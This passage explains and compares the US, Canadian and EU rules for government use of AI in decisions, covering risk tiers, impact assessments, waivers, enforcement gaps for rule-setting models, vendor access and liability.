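The main US rules for federal agencies come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in memo M-25-21. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" uses. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

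- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to housing, credit, jobs, government services and similar opportunities
- health, safety or critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, including sensitive government information.

The definition covers effects on an "individual or entity", so effects on a company can count, which they don't under most of the European list. The memo also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as deciding who gets a federal benefit, detecting fraud against government services and producing risk assessments of individuals for law enforcement. An official who thinks one of these uses doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing.

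As in the EU, human oversight doesn't remove a system from the category. But "principal basis" is open to interpretation. If a model ranks 10,000 factories, inspectors visit the top 100, and they base any fines on what they find, the ranking is the principal basis for the visits but not for the fines. Whether the tool is high-impact then depends on whether a visit counts as a significant effect, which the agency itself decides.

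The memo doesn't cover software that follows only human-written rules, however much harm it could do, so it wouldn't have covered Robodebt. It also covers only the part of a system that uses AI. In a system like the tax agency's Dependent Database, the safeguards could apply to the risk scores but not to the fixed rules.

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the tool, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff and provide human oversight. People affected must have access to human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these measures. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it.

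An agency can proceed without full compliance in two ways. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although they should follow the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. These rules make waivers visible, but the officer who grants them is also responsible for promoting AI at the agency.

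No outside body enforces the memo. The impact assessment needs an independent reviewer, but under the memo's wording that reviewer is someone else at the agency. OMB can ask for documents. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office can investigate under their own powers and embarrass an agency, as happened over the missing assessments at the Internal Revenue Service, but they can't order an agency to shut a system down. Vought also states that the memo creates no rights for the public. Someone wrongly refused a benefit can use the ordinary appeals, but can't go to court just because the agency skipped an assessment.

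### Telling people that a tool picked them

M-25-21's minimum safeguards don't include telling people that an agency used AI in their case. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) had recommended such disclosure a few months earlier. *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), ACUS's Recommendation 2024-5, covers tools that agencies use to find, investigate and prosecute violations. When an agency notifies a person or firm of an inspection or other action, ACUS recommends that the notice mention any algorithmic tool that provided a meaningful basis for it. ACUS also recommends that agencies list such tools on their websites, describe the tools' data and offer a way to complain.

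A taxpayer who reads that a model selected their return at least knows to ask about it. But agencies are free to ignore the recommendation, and it doesn't require them to explain the score. It also applies only within existing legal requirements, which would probably protect most confidential selection criteria from disclosure.

In the background report, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, Karanicolas (2024) argued that the existing approach relied too much on transparency. Publishing a list of tools doesn't give the public any influence over them. He was also sceptical of a "human in the loop", since the human's review isn't always meaningful. He criticised policies for using words like "fair" and "safe" without defining them or setting clear performance standards. The later memo M-25-21 has the same weakness, because it requires an agency to act when a high-impact system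 isn't performing "at an appropriate level" but doesn't define that level.

Karanicolas had doubts about risk assessment itself, because it works best for harms that are predictable and easy to count, and less well for harm to particular people. For example, an assessment might correctly report that a model wrongly delays 1% of 50,000 payments. This is useful for deciding whether to use the model, but it doesn't help the 500 people get their money. He wanted agencies to publish their assessments, plan for unlikely disasters and be willing to retire systems that fail. ACUS recommended that agencies assess risks, but did not call for them to publish the assessments.

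He considered FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets the security of cloud services, as a model for outside oversight. It was the most comprehensive model he found, but he wasn't sure it could handle so many different enforcement tools. Security reviewers can check many products against the same controls, whereas reviewers of enforcement tools would have to recognise different kinds of error for each use, such as a wrongly flagged factory or tax return.

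### Canada's impact levels

Canada bases the safeguards required for each automated system on the system's assessment score. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, applies to federal departments' systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in an administrative decision about a client, whether a person or a business. The directive also covers systems that follow fixed rules, so a Canadian system like Australia's Robodebt would need an assessment.

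Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some answers add risk points, and others earn points for measures that reduce the risk, such as consulting people or testing for bias. If $R$ is the risk score and $M$ the mitigation score, both as percentages of their maximum, the final score is

$$S=\begin{cases}R & \text{if } M<80\%\\ 0.85\,R & \text{if } M\geq 80\%\end{cases}$$

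A final score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. Level I is for decisions whose effects are brief and easy to reverse, and Level IV is for those whose effects are irreversible.

Suppose a department pays wage subsidies to small businesses and buys a model that flags claims for investigation. The real questionnaire has different totals, but with 100 risk points the scoring might look like this:

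| Area | The department's answers | Risk points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | The programme is under close public scrutiny | 9 of 15 |
| System | It ranks claims, and an official decides | 4 of 10 |
| Algorithm | It is a trade secret and hard to explain | 9 of 10 |
| Decision | It affects access to money | 3 of 5 |
| Impact | A delay of several months could close a shop | 19 of 30 |
| Data | It includes personal information from other departments | 14 of 30 |
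| Total | | 58 of 100 |

With 39 of 50 mitigation points, or 78%, the score stays at 58% and the system is at Level III. A person must then make the final decision, the department's most senior official must approve the system, and every refusal must come with an explanation. Two more mitigation points bring the department to 82%, which cuts the score to 49.3% and puts the system at Level II, where software may make decisions without a person.

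Rewarding precautions makes sense, since a department that tests for bias probably does less harm than one that doesn't. But a sharp threshold also rewards a department for finding two easy points on the form, even if the model makes as many mistakes as before and each one costs a shop just as much. The department also scores itself, though it must publish the result, so outsiders can challenge an implausible answer. From Level II upwards, an outside expert or other qualified reviewer must examine the system before it goes into use.

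The directive binds departments as a government instruction, not a statute. The Treasury Board itself must approve Level IV systems. Departments give clients notice and explanations that vary with the system's level, and must tell them how to challenge a decision. To challenge one, clients rely on ordinary appeals and the courts, much as Americans do.

Side by side, the rules look like this:

| | EU: GDPR | EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | US: M-25-21 | Canada: directive |
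|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public systems covered | Automated processing behind serious decisions about people | AI for listed uses | AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects | Systems that assist or replace judgement in administrative decisions |
| Assessment before use | Risks to people's rights from using their data | Technical compliance and effects on fundamental rights | Performance, data, benefits and effects on rights | Impact score, with expert review from Level II |
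| Who may inspect | Data protection authority | Market surveillance authority, which shares documents with rights bodies | Agency reviewer and OMB, plus auditors under other laws | Department, Treasury Board officials and reviewers they authorise |
| Who may order a stop | Data protection authority or court | Market surveillance authority | The agency | The department or the Treasury Board |
| What a person can demand | An explanation and, in many cases, human review | An explanation, and a way to complain | Human review and an appeal, when appropriate | Notice, an explanation and details of how to appeal |

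Of the three, only the EU has an outside regulator that can order a public agency to stop using a tool. But its AI Act has the narrowest coverage of regulators' tools and won't apply to older ones for years. Canada's rules cover simple software and business clients but leave enforcement inside government. The American memo has a broad definition and an unusually clear duty to stop, but each agency enforces that duty on itself.

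### Rules and tariffs slip through

Most of these duties arise from a decision about a particular person, so a model that helps set a general rule can affect far more people without triggering any of them.

Suppose an energy regulator in an EU country uses a model to forecast demand and, because of an error, sets the unit rate one cent too high. A household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays €30 too much, and ten million such households pay €300 million too much. Suppose also that software at a benefits agency wrongly refuses one household a €30 energy rebate. That household may be able to demand an explanation and a human review, but the ten million overcharged households can't, because setting the rate was not a decision about any of them individually.

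The AI Act wouldn't cover the forecast either. It lists some AI used in supplying electricity, gas and water, but that entry is about safety, not prices. If the model used smart-meter data from identifiable homes, the regulator might need to do a privacy assessment, but it could find that the data were secure without checking whether the tariff was right. Canada's directive applies only to administrative decisions about a client, so it wouldn't cover a national tariff.

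The American definition comes closest to covering general rules, because it includes effects on health and safety and doesn't require a decision about one person. If a language model wrote most of the reasoning for a pipeline safety rule, someone could fairly call its output a principal basis for the rule. But drafting rules isn't among the uses the memo presumes to be high-impact, and the agency would probably reply that its officials made the decision.

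The gap is defensible because regulators usually have to consult the public on general rules, publish reasons and defend them in court, whereas someone refused a rebate gets no public consultation. Individual rights would also fit a tariff poorly, since ten million people would each receive an explanation of the same forecast. Consumers need the regulator to publish the model's past errors, test it against other forecasts and correct the price when the forecast turns out wrong, as the UK government agreed to do for the Warm Home Discount. None of the four sets of rules applies these duties to the use of a price-setting model as such.

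A risk model can also contain a general rule, such as the Internal Revenue Service's choice to pursue overclaimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. A taxpayer might learn from an individual explanation that a missing birth record raised their score, but the explanation wouldn't give them a way to contest the model's goal. An assessment of the whole system before use is a better place to question that goal, provided that the assessment form covers it.

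### Who can open a purchased model, and who pays

Agencies buy many of their models, and the developers may be unwilling to show how the models work. The European list also covers systems used by contractors on a public authority's behalf, which the European Commission says is meant to stop agencies from avoiding the rules by outsourcing. The vendor usually has the provider's duties and the agency has the user's, but an agency that puts its own name on the system or substantially changes it can become the provider.

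Under the GDPR, a contractor that handles personal data for an agency must let the agency inspect how it does so. For purchased software, Canada goes further by requiring its departments to obtain every released version of the proprietary components. The government must also keep the right to test them for an investigation or court case and to let outside experts examine them. Similar access would have helped the Dutch identity data office, which didn't know what its passport photo software was analysing.

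In the United States, an agency without access to a model's code or data must test it by sending it queries or by giving the vendor test cases and collecting the results. This can reveal bad outputs, but the vendor might tune its model to the test cases, so Vought encourages agencies to check for that. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that a companion memo, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI. The best time for an agency to negotiate inspection rights is before it signs the contract, because the vendor still wants the sale.

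A person harmed by a decision will usually have to claim against the agency, since it made the decision and they have no contract with the vendor. Under the GDPR they can claim compensation from whoever controlled the unlawful use of their data. A contractor is liable if it broke its own duties or ignored the agency's lawful instructions. The person may also have a claim against a company that calculates a decisive score, because under SCHUFA that company may itself be making the decision.

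The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so someone sent a false debt notice couldn't claim under them unless it also caused a covered harm, such as a recognised psychiatric illness. In the United States, a general waiver makes the federal government liable for many kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims about assessing or collecting tax and about officials' policy choices. A taxpayer can often get a wrong bill cancelled without being compensated for the months spent disputing it.

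Whether the agency can recover its costs from the vendor depends largely on the contract. If a faulty model causes €2 million in wrong payments and the contract caps the vendor's liability at €200,000, the public pays the other €1.8 million.
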